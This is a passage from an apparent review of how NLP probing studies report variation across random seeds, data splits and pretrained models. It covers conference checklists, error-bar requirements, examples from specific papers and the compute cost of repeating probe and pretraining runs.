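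Accepted papers have included their completed Responsible NLP checklists since EMNLP 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao analyzed 3,214 of these checklists. Authors answered "yes" more often to the questions on experiments and data than to those on risks and human participants. In main-conference papers, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" to an applicable question were empty or at most ten words long.

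Neither study checked the authors' answers against their papers, so the answers can't show how much practice has improved since 2018, when 10% of papers reported a distribution. Magnusson and colleagues found higher rates than in the 2018 sample for 8 of 10 items, but warn that authors probably overstate what they report.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has gone further. In 2023 it asked about error bars "with respect to the random seed", and in 2024 it added that authors should make clear which sources of variation the bars capture (quoted in Recht 2025, *standard error of what now*). Recht supports checking whether a result is stable, but criticizes the growing list of rules as "statistics creep". The 2024 addition is useful for probing because error bars over probe seeds, data splits and pretrained models look the same on a graph.

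### What do probing papers report?

Practice varies widely, even among careful studies. *DirectProbe* (2021) trained each classifier ten times with different initial weights and reported the average accuracy. It then took the best test accuracy among several classifier designs for each representation, which reintroduced some of the chance variation that averaging had removed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra kept the best of three runs, which made little difference because the runs were very similar. Stacey and colleagues put their results from several seeds in an appendix.

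Liang and colleagues used three to five training seeds for the image models they probed. They also state that their confidence intervals exclude variation from retraining the probes, so readers know what the intervals cover.

The data used for tuning can matter as much as the number of runs. For some of its results, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* chooses the penalty using a separate pool of labeled examples that it does not count as training data. The paper discloses this and describes it as a stand-in for an expert who would pick good settings by hand. A user with only a handful of labeled examples and no such expert might get a lower score.

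### Is all this too expensive?

Training many small probes usually takes little compute. Suppose the two-layer study includes a control task for each layer, tries 20 settings for each of the four combinations of layer and task, and then trains 16 new probes for each combination. At one minute per probe, the 144 probes would take less than two and a half hours. Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes for one paper.

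Running time is a better objection for larger classifiers. At 1.9 hours per run, the same 144 runs with the frozen-ELMo classifier from *Show Your Work* would take 11 days on one graphics processor. A researcher could use fewer runs and limit the claim to larger gaps, or stop weak runs early during tuning. Dodge and colleagues also stress that their 2019 checklist is for reporting experiments a team has already run, which takes almost no extra time.

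Repeating the pretraining is much more expensive than repeating the probes. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) pretrained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds. All six models learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads. Xu calls repeating pretraining this way "cost-prohibitive" for models with a billion parameters or more. Researchers who can't afford it can still repeat the probes and, as Aribandi and colleagues advise, limit their claim to the model they tested.
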